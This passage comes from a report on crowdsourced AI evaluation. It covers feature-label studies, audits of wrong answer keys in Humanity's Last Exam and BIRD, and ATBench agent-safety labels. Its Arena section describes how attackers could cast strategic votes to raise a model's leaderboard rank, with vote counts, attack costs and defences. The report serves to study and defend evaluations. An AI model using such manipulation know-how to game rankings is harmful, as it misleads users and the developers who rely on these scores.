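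Linear Explanations used SigLIP to choose its labels, and the experiment also used SigLIP to select the test pictures and settle the workers' disagreements. Without SigLIP's guesses in that last step, Linear Explanations' lead over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant in either model (p = 0.06 and 0.43), but its lead over the other three methods remained significant. The workers' answers are therefore good evidence that Linear Explanations beat those three methods, but only weak evidence that it beat CLIP-Dissect.

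SigLIP without human workers had only about 15% more error than the human study. The team's tests suggest using the model alone if a project can collect fewer than 100 ratings per label, and combining it with human ratings for 100 to 1,000. People alone gave the best results only above about 1,000 ratings per label. A popular volunteer project could reach that number. Galaxy Zoo's 36 million votes would supply 1,000 ratings for each of 36,000 labels, which is many for a study but a small fraction of the features in a large language model.

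The benefit of choosing informative pictures also depends on how well the model already recognises what a label describes. When SigLIP's guesses were almost perfect, this choice cut the average error from 68% to 9%. When its guesses were little better than chance, the error barely fell, from 27.1% to 26.8%. The method therefore helps most with labels that a model could check by itself, and very little with those that most need people.

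### How raters can favour simple labels

Oikarinen and colleagues warn that workers without specialist knowledge might favour simple labels over complex ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to ibexes, a kind of wild goat, which appear in 1% of the pictures. The label "ibex" is exactly right, but if raters miss 40% of the ibexes and mistakenly see an ibex in 1% of the other pictures, the label's measured correlation with the neuron's responses falls to 0.47. Suppose also that another 1% of the pictures show other horned animals, and that raters recognise horns perfectly. Half the pictures that fit the label "animal with horns" don't activate the neuron, but that label scores 0.70.

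More votes won't help if most raters don't know what an ibex looks like. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend experts for specialised labels. It could be cheaper to show raters a few clear examples first, but this works only if the examples are enough to teach the distinction.

### One label for many features

A simple label may also be true of many features. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) reanalysed 722 features from two small language models. Experts rather than a crowd had written the labels, and they had detailed information about each feature. They used only 235 distinct labels, and 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features at 18 places in the models.

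These labels may be true, since a model may well track plural nouns in many places. But they omit real differences that the experts' notes describe, such as one feature responding in algebra and another in scientific writing. Someone who read only the label would not know which feature it described. On average, reading a label leaves as much uncertainty as choosing among about seven equally likely features.

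The 82% figure probably overstates the problem for features in general. Almost all the most common labels concern grammatical number, such as "plural subjects" and "promotes singular verbs", so the experts were evidently working on a narrow group of related features. McCann also reports removing just one duplicate from lists of 470 and 277 features, which would leave 746, not 722. But counting only identical wording misses labels that mean nearly the same thing, such as "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases).

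McCann expects machine-written labels to overlap at least as much, because machines are given fewer examples and the usual scores don't penalise overlap, but did not test this. These scores compare a label's predictions with only one feature's activity, so "plural nouns" can score well for all 101 features.

McCann suggests two remedies. The first is to divide a label's score by the number of features that share it. This costs almost nothing, but it punishes accurate labels for common kinds of feature, and a labeller could avoid the penalty by adding a meaningless word. The second is more promising:

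1. Find several features that usually respond to the same texts as the one being tested.
2. For each of them, choose pairs of passages. In each pair, one passage activates only the feature being tested, and the other activates only its neighbour.
3. Give a rater the label and ask which passage fits it better.

A label that describes both features equally well will score about 50%, the same as guessing. McCann designed the test for a model judge, but volunteers could easily take it too, because they would only have to choose between two options and the correct answer is already known. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, a label needs 32 comparisons. If five volunteers made each comparison, testing all 722 labels would take about 116,000 answers. The hard part would be showing enough of each passage for people to see the difference.

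### Do people and models apply labels in the same way?

Researchers now often use a model to test labels, and some have compared its answers with people's. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid three people from a university to repeat GPT-5-mini's work on 30 features. For each feature, each person read passages that activated it, wrote a label, and predicted which of 15 new passages would activate it. On average, 97.3% of a person's 450 predictions matched the model's.

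A match rate that high could simply reflect a low base rate. In a sample list from Jin and colleagues for a label about round shapes, about five of the 15 passages fit. The table shows how kappa would change with the share of passages that raters mark, assuming the people and the model mark equal shares.

| Share of passages marked | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa if 97.3% match |
|---|---|---|
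| 1 in 3 | 56% | 0.94 |
| 1 in 15 | 88% | 0.78 |
| 1 in 100 | 98% | below 0 |

If the sample list is typical, chance explains little of the agreement, and the easiness of the passages probably explains more. Most of the passages that don't fit the label have nothing to do with shapes. One lists countries, and another is about success in trading. Only the one that mentions the "eleventh round" of a racing season comes close. A person could judge nearly every passage correctly by looking for the words "round" and "circular". Agreement would probably be lower on passages chosen because they almost fit the label.

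People and GPT-5-mini can also agree on a wrong answer. In the larger evaluation, the model correctly predicted whether a passage would activate a feature about 92% of the time for most types of autoencoder. If people were equally accurate and their errors were independent of the model's, their answers would match the model's on only about 85% of passages. The 92% comes from a larger set of features, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the people and the model made most of their mistakes on the same passages.

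We would expect that if the labels were wrong, since everyone who applies a wrong label correctly makes the same mistakes. Jin and colleagues tested whether GPT-5-mini could replace human raters. Their result supports using it for easy passages, but doesn't show that the labels were right.

They also scored each feature using the human predictions and compared these scores with the model's. The correlation averaged 0.74 and ranged from 0.63 to 0.86 across annotators. This is lower than the match rate might suggest, partly because each annotator differed from the model on only about 12 predictions. With 30 features, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. People and the model agree well about individual passages but less reliably about which features are easiest to interpret.

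In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) set the harder task of describing both what activates a feature and what the feature makes the model do. For example, a feature might respond to cats and make the model more likely to write "cute". Two researchers experienced in this field rated descriptions of 40 features without seeing the model judge's scores. One agreed with the judge on whether the description was good enough for 38 of the features, and the other agreed for 37. The rank correlations were 0.81 and 0.78.

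These figures are encouraging, but two AI models agreed on only 80.4% of such decisions in a larger set, so the 40 features may have been unusually clear. Liu and colleagues also found that 70.7% of features with reliable descriptions at both ends had different meanings at each end. A volunteer who sees only the passages that activate a feature, as Neuronpedia's players did, is unlikely to discover what the feature makes the model do.

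### Labels that need medical knowledge

Few studies have used experts to test specialised labels. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained a sparse autoencoder on medical questions and documents and asked five medical experts to predict activations from its feature labels. The test paired each of 30 features with one passage, and half of the passages activated their feature. The experts' average answers were right for 27 of the 30 passages and had a correlation of 0.81 with the real activations. All three errors were missed activations.

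Base rates can't explain this result, since someone who always gave the same answer would get only 15 right. Selection may explain part of it, because Bouchacourt and Brison drew the 30 features from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores. The result therefore shows that experts can use the best labels, but not that typical labels are good. Averaging five answers also removed some individual errors.

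The study had no group of non-experts, so it doesn't show how much medical training helped. Some labels probably don't require it, such as the one for a feature about bone. For others it could matter a great deal. A passage that strongly activates the "kidney stones" feature contains the word "urolithiasis", the medical name for stones in the urinary system, and a volunteer who didn't know the word might answer "no".

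A project could find out cheaply which labels need experts by giving the same passages to volunteers and a few specialists. If volunteers do as well as the specialists on "bone" but much worse on "kidney stones", only labels like "kidney stones" need specialists. Letting volunteers look up words might further reduce how many labels do, since the difficulty here is vocabulary rather than judgement.

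### What people can still add

There is little evidence that people write better labels than machines, and it is old. Neuronpedia's players competed with GPT-4 in 2023. In 2024, EleutherAI compared models with only one human labeller, who covered 35 features, and concluded that people and models produce similar explanations. EleutherAI also noted that people don't always write labels to get high scores, so a label that a person finds helpful may do badly in an automatic test. None of these studies compared volunteers with the models of 2026, which would probably be faster and cheaper even if their labels were no better.

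People may be more useful for noticing patterns in the machines' mistakes. One early Neuronpedia player remarked that many neurons respond to particular keywords or turns of phrase, while the suggested explanations mostly described vague sentiments and topics. This is one person's impression, but it concerns a whole class of labels, and researchers could test it by checking whether narrower labels predict activations better.

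Volunteers could also look for counterexamples. In 2024, EleutherAI found that models were not good at writing near misses, which are texts that almost contain a concept. Models have since improved. Liu and colleagues built a system that writes its own near misses, and its labels scored 91.4% on a measure that combines covering the right texts with excluding the wrong ones. But the same model proposes the label and writes the tests. If it labels a feature as responding to weekdays and overlooks deadlines as an alternative, it may not test the phrase "the end of the month".

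A new version of the game could therefore reward players for proving a label wrong. A player would write a passage that fits the label, and the computer would check whether it activated the feature. Other players would confirm that the passage fits the label, which the computer can't measure. Unlike the biology games that hide the science from players, this one would need to explain its purpose, because people have to understand a label before they can find its exceptions. Vague labels would be the easiest to disprove, so the scoring would no longer favour "the word 'cat'" over "'cat' after a colour".

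## Audits of question sets written by large groups

A computer can check a feature label against the feature's measured activity, but checking the answer to a test question requires someone other than its author to work it out, and few people can do that for a very hard question. The best-studied question set written by a large group is Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 difficult academic questions for AI models. It tests knowledge and reasoning, not alignment, and experts competing for prizes wrote it, so it is only indirect evidence about volunteers in alignment research. But several groups have checked its answers, and amateurs would probably find the same mistakes at least as hard to avoid.

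### How the exam chose its questions

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, collected questions from nearly 1,000 contributors at more than 500 institutions. Most contributors were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees, according to the exam's main paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

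Each question went through four steps:

1. The contributor wrote a question with a short answer and an explanation of the solution.
2. Several leading models of the time tried to answer it. A question with a written answer went forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could go forward if one model got it right, since that might have been luck.
3. Between one and three reviewers with graduate degrees in the field suggested improvements.
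4. Organisers and expert reviewers approved the best questions.

Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to write questions that the models would answer incorrectly, and about 13,000 succeeded. The reviewers narrowed these to about 6,000 candidates, from which the organisers chose a public set and a private one.

The organisers didn't expect reviewers to verify every solution in full, because many questions were very specialised. Reviewers mainly checked that questions followed the guidelines, and The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that they spent only a few minutes on each. A wrong answer could therefore pass review if it looked plausible. It was also very likely to pass the screening by models, because a model counted as wrong whenever its answer differed from the author's.

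### Why hard questions collect wrong answers

Suppose 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong answer in the key, and no model ever happened to give the same wrong answer. All 3,500 of those attempts would have passed the filter, and they would make up 27% of the 13,000 that passed. In general, if $e$ is the share of submissions with wrong keys, $f$ is the chance that such a submission passes, and $s$ is the share of all submissions that pass, then the share of wrong keys after filtering is

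$$e' = \frac{e f}{s}.$$

Here $s$ is about 0.19, so the filter could have multiplied the error rate by as much as 5.4. The real figure was probably lower, because some of the 70,000 attempts may have been revisions of the same question, and models sometimes make the same mistake as the author.

The problem gets worse as models improve. Better models answer more of the sound questions correctly, so $s$ falls, but even a perfect model is marked wrong on a question whose answer key is wrong.

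Wrong labels can be concentrated among the images that classifiers get wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) studied ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found wrong labels on 11.1% of all the images but on 61% of those that all 66 image classifiers got wrong. Difficult images don't always have more wrong labels, though. ImageNet-A, a published set of difficult images, had wrong labels on about 10%, no more than the full collection.

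The filter does protect the answer key against some of the chatbot errors that worry researchers who collect text from crowds. If a contributor had copied an answer from one of the models in the check, that model would probably have given the same answer again, and the question would have failed the check.

An alignment project that kept only the questions on which models "misbehave" would have the same problem. Suppose a volunteer shares the common but mistaken belief that Reno is east of Los Angeles. She writes a question in which the user says that Reno is west of Los Angeles, and marks any model that agrees as a flatterer. Every well-informed model would agree with the user and fail, so the filter would keep the question and the project would record honest answers as flattery.

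### How many answers are wrong

Estimates for Humanity's Last Exam range from 15% to 73%, mostly because the audits counted different things.

| Audit | Questions | What counted against a question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The makers' general audit | A sample of 200 from the whole exam | Experts disagreed with the answer after discussion | 15.4% |
| The makers' specialist audit | A biology, chemistry and health subset | Experts disagreed after several reviews | 18% |
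| The same specialist audit, counted differently | The same subset | At least one expert disagreed | 25% |
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Published evidence conflicted with the answer | 29% |
| HLE-Verified | All 2,500 | Reviewers could not confirm the question and answer as they stood | 73% |

For the general audit, the makers recruited students from leading American universities to solve 200 questions in full. Organisers, authors and students discussed each suspected error until they agreed. The makers then removed or revised questions with similar problems and repeated the audit on a new sample of 200. This second audit gave the 15.4% figure. With a sample that size, the true figure could easily be five points higher or lower.

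FutureHouse, which builds AI systems that search scientific literature, combined such a system with human review and found published evidence that conflicted with the answers to 29% (± 3.7 points) of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. Those answers may still be right, because published papers can be mistaken and some contributors based their questions on their own experiments. But a model shouldn't lose marks for following the published evidence, so many of these questions are unsuitable for an exam even if their answers are right.

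The makers' specialist audit put the error rate at 25% if one expert's objection was enough to count a question as flawed, and at 18% if more than one had to object. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI prefer the lower figure because a lone objector may lack a crucial piece of information. In several cases, one reviewer knew of something the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper, that confirmed the question writer's answer. Counting single objections also produces more false alarms: if three reviewers each independently object to 5% of sound questions, about 14% of sound questions will draw at least one objection. But a lone objector may also be the only reviewer who knows of a paper that refutes the answer, so the true error rate for that subset is probably between the two figures.

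The 73% comes from *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It is not an error rate, because the team, from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, required positive evidence that a question was sound before passing it. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the explanation separately. The team also ran several AI models on each question eight times to find where their answers strongly conflicted with the answer key. Alibaba's own experts then passed 668 questions without changes.

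Two outside teams independently proposed repairs to many of the remaining questions, and internal experts chose or combined them to produce 1,143 repaired questions. The last 689 are labelled "uncertain", often because nobody could settle the matter. Zhai and colleagues attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can usually agree on an answer, so most of the flagged questions in engineering and the humanities stayed uncertain.

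Some of the real mistakes were simple. One answer key placed the damage causing a complete oculomotor palsy, a paralysis affecting eye movement, in the wrong part of the brain. Other repairs changed only notation or the explanation. A bad explanation doesn't lower a model's score, because the exam grades only the final answer.

Such differences occur with other tests too. Estimates of the error rate in BIRD, a test of whether models can turn ordinary questions into database queries, range from about 7% to more than 50%. *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) attributes the range to differences in the auditors' methods and in what they called an error. An audit is much more useful if it reports wrong answers, ambiguous questions and bad explanations separately.

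### What the repairs did to the scores

Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs. They also reported separate scores for the ones whose wording or answer they had changed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

| Model | All questions, before | All questions, after | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
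|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |

These scores give a rough estimate of how many questions had faults that could affect a score. If the overall gain came only from the changed questions, it should equal the gain on those questions multiplied by their share of the exam. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points overall and 38.04 on the changed questions, so those questions made up about 26% of the exam. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and two other models also give 26%.

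That figure is much closer to FutureHouse's 29% than the 73% suggests, though it covers all subjects, leaves out any errors among the uncertain questions, and may include harmless changes of wording. Together, the audits suggest that between 15% and 30% of the questions had a wrong answer or a serious flaw.

The higher scores don't prove that every repair was right, because AI models suggested some of them. If the experts sometimes accepted a model's mistake, other models that made the same mistake would have gained points. Alibaba also develops the Qwen models, one of which was in the comparison. That model gained 8.2 points overall, no more than its competitors, so there is no sign that the repairs favoured it.

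Repairing the exam changed the scores a lot but left the models in the same order, apart from separating two that had tied. Someone using the original exam would have chosen the same model as the best, but would have underestimated how close the models were to expert knowledge.

As models improve, wrong answers in the key account for a larger share of their apparent failures. Suppose 15.4% of the answers in the key to *Humanity's Last Exam* are wrong and models never get credit for those questions. OpenAI's o1 scored 8%, so about 17% of its apparent failures would be due to errors in the key. The top score on Scale Labs' page for the exam is now 54.8%, and for that model the share would be about 34%. A perfect model would score about 85%, and all its apparent failures would be due to errors in the key.

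*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) examined tests on which models already scored very highly and found that, for most of them, bad labels or questions caused the majority of apparent errors. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts rechecked answers marked wrong on six physics tests, and faults in the tests explained 63% of the cases.

### Questions about safety and behaviour

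Large groups have also written questions about model behaviour, but nobody seems to have published a thorough audit of a safety test written by volunteers. The nearest precedent is BIG-bench, which researchers began assembling in 2021. More than 400 people contributed over 200 tasks through a public website in return for co-authorship. Most of the tasks tested knowledge or reasoning, and a few tested social bias. BIG-bench shows that an open call can attract a wide variety of tests, but its contributors were mostly researchers, so it doesn't show that amateurs would write sound ones. The flaw reports at DEF CON 2024 also tested behaviour, but expert judges assessed them one by one.

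Existing reviews of safety tests mostly examine problems other than wrong answers. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) criticizes commonly used sets for being small, typically with 100 to 500 harmful requests, and for the low quality of those requests. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) examined the code for 31 safety tests and found that only 39% of it ran without changes. This result doesn't measure how many of the answers are right, because a test can run perfectly and still have a bad answer key.

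*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) partially audited HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which paid workers chose the better of two chatbot replies. It used three AI models to recheck choices in the test set. One model flagged 191 choices as errors, but only 118 of these were flagged by at least two models, and 38 by all three. The number of "errors" therefore depended heavily on how strict the checker was, and some may reflect different preferences.

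ATBench provides clearer evidence about which safety labels are difficult, although no crowd was involved. It contains 1,000 records of AI agents at work, including the user's requests, the tools the agent used and the agent's replies. AI models generated the records and their labels, and five team members then checked the whole set (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *ATBench*). Two people reviewed each record separately, and a third settled any disagreement.

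Every record has a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". Each unsafe record also has detailed labels for where the risk came from, how the agent failed, and what harm resulted. In a separate study, three graduate students who did research on agent safety chose detailed labels for 50 unsafe records. The last column shows how often their choices matched the corrected labels.

| Label | Choices | Corrected in the audit | Match with independent labels |
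|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe | 2 | 5 of 1,000 (0.5%) | Not measured |
| Source of the risk | 8 | 64 of 497 (13%) | 85% |
| How the agent failed | 14 | 67 of 497 (13%) | 67% |
| Resulting harm | 10 | 34 of 497 (7%) | 85% |

The audit changed only five safe-or-unsafe verdicts but 165 detailed labels, spread over 129 of the unsafe records. Broad distinctions caused much less trouble than fine ones, as they did for volunteers who identified animals or plants. The broad verdict was also easier for the generating system because it had planned whether each agent would behave safely. Records of real agents would probably need more corrections.

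The last two columns also suggest that checking an existing label is a weak test. The reviewers changed 13% of the labels for how the agent failed, but people who chose their own labels disagreed with the corrected version 33% of the time. Reviewers who see a defensible label may accept it even if they would have chosen another. The safe-or-unsafe verdicts might therefore be less certain than the five corrections suggest. The best AI model in the study matched them only 76% of the time, though it may have been a poor judge. New human verdicts would help settle the question.

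### Independent answers before release

The most useful safeguard is probably to have someone answer each question without seeing the author's answer. Suppose a project has 1,000 candidate questions, 200 of them with wrong answer keys. A solver correctly answers 80% of the 800 sound questions and makes the same mistake as the author on 5% of the 200 with wrong keys. The project immediately accepts every question on which the solver and the author agree.

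Accepting only the questions where the solver's answer matches the key would keep 640 sound questions and ten with wrong keys, so the error rate would fall from 20% to 1.5%. An expert would have to review the other 350, which include 160 sound questions that the solver got wrong. Discarding all 350 would save the expert's time but remove many of the hardest questions.

Comparing a solver's answer with the author's key works only if the two people make different mistakes. If both consult the same chatbot or share a misconception, they might agree on half of the wrong keys. The project would then accept 100 questions with wrong keys, or 13.5% of all the questions it accepted. Solvers should therefore work without chatbots and ideally come from a different background from the author.

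Independent solving is expensive for questions as hard as those in Humanity's Last Exam. If two experts each spent an hour on every question at $100 an hour, checking 2,500 questions would cost $500,000, the same as the exam's prize fund. That would still be reasonable for a test that many companies use to compare their models, and the organisers could save money by checking only the finalists. They could also hold back part of each prize until a solver had confirmed the answer, which would give contributors more reason to check their own work.

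Most alignment questions would take little work to check, and volunteers usually do well when they choose from a short list. For a question about behaviour, a checker could read two or three sample replies and decide which ones pass, without seeing the author's verdict. Disagreement between the checker and the author would often reveal an unclear rule before the question was given to a model. A question that only its author can answer is a poor choice for a volunteer project, even if it is very difficult for models.

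### Corrections after release

Readers will find some errors that checkers missed, so a project needs a way for them to report these. Scale AI ran a bug bounty that offered rewards for finding significant errors in Humanity's Last Exam until March 21, 2025. The organisers checked each report, consulting the question's author where necessary. They removed the confirmed errors, along with questions that a web search could easily answer, and replaced some of them from a reserve. The public set shrank from 2,700 questions to 2,500.

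FutureHouse published its findings in July 2025, after the bounty had closed, so the bounty had evidently missed many errors. This isn't surprising, because finding an error in a specialised question requires somebody with the right knowledge to look at that question, and the bounty closed within months of the exam's release. Open reporting is a good addition to systematic checking but can't replace it.

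Even a careful review after release can miss most of the errors. Zhou and colleagues checked 200 random BIRD questions by hand and judged 68 of the answers wrong. In November 2025, BIRD's maintainers released a new version after a quality review led by five PhD students and industry engineers, who drew on a year of user reports. The new version left 47 of the 68 answers unchanged. The maintainers may not have considered all 47 wrong, but the reviewers also faced the complicated questions and tedium that had probably caused many of the original mistakes.

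Zhou and colleagues propose using AI models to find suspicious answers. Their system, SALUS, has four models from different companies write their own database queries and compares the results with the official ones. It combines many imperfect signals by estimating how reliable each is from their patterns of agreement, much as Dawid and Skene did with doctors' notes. On 298 questions with carefully checked labels, SALUS scored 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rises with errors found and falls with false alarms. A simple majority vote of the four models scored 0.89, so a small project could get most of the benefit from the vote alone.

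Database queries suit this approach because a computer can run two queries and compare the results. Questions about manipulation or flattery have no such test. Letting models correct the question sets used to test them is also risky, since a mistake common to all four would look like an error in the answer key. People should therefore use the models to prioritize questions for rechecking, but make the corrections themselves and spot-check the rest.

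Corrections make old and new scores harder to compare. Humanity's Last Exam now has a separate version, HLE-Rolling, whose updates incorporate feedback from outside experts. According to Scale Labs, the release of September 17, 2026 also replaced some easy questions with harder ones. Correcting the answer key tends to raise scores, while harder questions lower them, so a change in a model's score between versions could have either cause. A volunteer project could separate the two effects by correcting errors in one release and changing the difficulty in another. If it also keeps the old versions and the models' original answers, anyone can regrade most past results when an answer key changes, without running the models again.

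## Simulations and cases of dishonest contributions

Most of the wrong answers in those question sets were probably honest mistakes. An open project also has to expect some contributors who don't care whether their work is right, and perhaps a few who want it to be wrong.

Careless contributors click through without reading. Reward-seekers submit whatever earns them money, rank or credit. Hostile contributors want a particular result, such as a bad score for a rival's model. Suppose 1,000 people vote on which of two chatbots, A or B, is safer, and honest voters prefer B by 52% to 48%. If 100 voters are careless and choose at random, B still wins by about 518 to 482. If those 100 are hostile and all vote for A, A wins by 532 to 468.

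One person with 100 accounts can do the same damage as 100 hostile people. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack.

### Chatbot Arena

Researchers have studied these problems most closely on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website that ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor writes a prompt, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the names. Anyone can vote and voters are unpaid, so they resemble a volunteer crowd more than most groups in AI research do.

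The ranking uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a score $\xi$ and chooses the scores that best fit all the votes:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{\xi_A}}{e^{\xi_A}+e^{\xi_B}}.$$

Developers have a motive to cheat because a high rank is good publicity. Outsiders can have one too, because they can bet on the rankings. Struct, a website with data on prediction markets, lists a bet on whether the AI company xAI would have the top score by the end of 2025. The bet had 121 traders and a trading volume of about $318,000.

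*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated how many hostile votes it would take to change the ranking. The researchers used records of 1.7 million real votes to simulate an attacker. They assumed that the attacker could recognise the target model's replies 95% of the time and voted only when that model seemed to be present.

| Change in rank | Hostile votes | Prompts submitted |
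|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Moving a model by one place usually took fewer than 1,000 votes. One exception was the third-placed model, which had far more votes than the others near the top and needed 3,125 hostile votes to fall one place. The site chooses models at random, so the target rarely appeared and the attacker had to submit many more prompts than votes.

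The researchers also worked out what an attack would cost. If it takes $N$ prompts and the site allows $m$ per account, the cost is

$$\left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{setup}},$$

where the three $c$ terms are the price of an account, the price of each prompt and the one-off cost of preparation. Without any defences, only the preparation matters, and the researchers put it at $440. Requiring a login makes accounts more expensive, and limiting each account's activity means the attacker needs more of them. Tests to tell people from programs add a cost to every action. Ignoring repeated prompts would add about $2.20 per prompt, so moving from second place to first would cost about $99,000. That would deter a prankster, though perhaps not a company with a product to launch.

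Arena already had bot detection, limits on activity and a check for unusual voters. It worked with the researchers to add logins and more bot tests, and said at the time that it knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking.

These defences also affect honest users. People may ask different questions, or stay away, if they have to identify themselves. The researchers suggest that a site could base its limit on the median user's activity, but this would restrict the busiest half of the crowd. That would seriously harm a project like Space Warps, which depended on a tiny share of its volunteers. Another proposed defence is to show users slightly false rankings. An attacker who copied typical votes from a false ranking would be easier to detect, but honest readers would get less accurate information. Arena now invites people in its *FAQ* to submit as many votes as they like, though it counts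 only votes cast before the models' names appear.

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested the defences of Arena's live site in October 2024. They had a program submit 100 prompts and vote on the replies, always choosing "tie" to avoid distorting the ranking. The bot checks didn't stop it, although Arena may have discarded the votes later.

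They also simulated bad votes in a public set of about 55,000 votes. When 10% of votes were hostile, the three models they tested rose from 21st to 17th, from 39th to 28th and from 36th to 29th. When 10% were random, one model stayed where it was, one rose five places and one fell five. Careless votes can therefore change rankings too, at least for models with few votes, as these three together appeared in fewer than 10% of the comparisons.

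A site can't easily remove careless voters by looking for people who disagree with the others. Zhao and colleagues asked four committed students to compare answers to open-ended questions, with clear criteria and unlimited time. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from only about −0.12 to 0.27, so a filter based on disagreement would make conscientious people look careless. The researchers suggest comparing each user's overall ranking of the models with other people's, since people who disagree about single replies often agree about which models are better.

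A newer study, *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), examined 55 models and about 100,000 votes. Fewer than 2,000 strategic votes were enough to raise many models by two or three places, and up to 10,000 raised some by as many as 20. Votes on comparisons between other models could help, because a model's rank also depends on its rivals' scores. Choosing prompts that suited the model or entering extra models into the ranking could help too. Together, these methods raised a model by up to 45 places. The live site has far more votes, so the same number of false ones would have less effect there.

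Organisers remove two of these opportunities when they write the prompts and choose the models themselves. They would normally do both in a project where volunteers judge a fixed set of chatbot replies, but volunteers could still cast false votes.

A developer can also gain an unfair advantage without any false votes by privately testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) cites a developer that tested 27 versions. If all 27 were equally good, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors too high. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the score of a model first tested in private remains preliminary until the model receives enough new votes after its release. New votes are a good remedy because a version that scored highest by luck is unlikely to get the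 same advantage again.

### When two honest votes decide the winner

A ranking can also change easily when nobody has cheated. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model. Removing two votes (0.003%) from a set of 57,477 Arena votes moved the second-placed version of GPT-4 into first, ahead of another version. It had lost both votes to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th.

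This finding concerns fragility, or how little it takes to change a conclusion. The researchers searched the complete data for the most influential votes, which an attacker couldn't simply delete. They had no evidence that either vote was dishonest, and the two voters may have had unusual tastes or pressed the wrong button. The two versions of GPT-4 scored almost the same, so the sensible response is to report a tie, and catching dishonest voters would not make the result more certain.

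The top rank was much harder to change in a smaller set of comparisons, made by experts on 80 carefully designed questions. Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of its 3,355 votes, or 2.7%, to change the winner. They think the experts and the questions probably explain this. But that test had only six models, and its top two came from different companies, so the gap between them may have been wider. Rankings based on basketball results, which don't involve votes, were also easy to change. Removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team.

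Khosravi and Huo's method directly measures how much cheating a result could withstand. Suppose model A wins 6,000 of 10,000 comparisons with model B. If the two were equal, an attacker could have produced that result by adding 2,000 false wins to 8,000 genuine votes split evenly. An attacker who could alter existing votes would need to change only 1,000. In general, if A wins a share $\tfrac12+\delta$ of the votes, the result can withstand nearly $2\delta$ forged votes for each vote collected, or $\delta$ if the attacker can alter votes. The published figure is somewhat lower because it also allows for chance.

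In a set of 1.8 million Arena votes, clear leads could withstand about 2,000 forged votes. When the method tested every pair of models at once, it could not confirm that GPT-4o was ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even with no forged votes. The guarantee holds against an attacker who watches the published results and waits for the best moment to forge votes. The method can't detect whether an attack has happened, but a project could publish the number of forged votes each result can withstand, so that readers know which results a small group could have faked.

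### Contributions written by chatbots

Chatbots have made careless and reward-seeking work much easier to produce. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* that 33% to 46% of workers on a small Mechanical Turk task had used a language model. Xu and Malkin's more recent estimates from 2025, described earlier, were over 80% on the same site and under 10% on Prolific. The Prolific figure may be too low, because typing out or rewording a chatbot's answer leaves fewer signs than pasting it. No comparable measurement seems to exist for unpaid volunteers, who have less reason to save time.

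Bug bounties, in which organisations pay outsiders for reports of security flaws in software, show what can happen when convincing reports become easy to write. Like red-teaming contests, they attract people seeking rewards, and someone must check each claim. The volunteers and staff who maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received so many bad AI-written reports that they ended their bounty in January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's conclusion that rewards gave people too much incentive to invent problems. ITPro reports that Google has also paused a bounty for open-source software because of automated submissions, most of them invalid.

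Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, had already tried several other remedies, according to LWN, a news site about free software. He required people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. Bans failed because people could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat but didn't stop the bad reports.

Ending the rewards may have worked better. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the junk had stopped and that curl was receiving more and better reports than before. This is encouraging for projects that don't pay. But curl had also changed the website where it accepts reports, and AI tools had improved, so ending the rewards may not fully explain the change. Good reports still take time to check, and even honest contributors could overwhelm a project with few reviewers.

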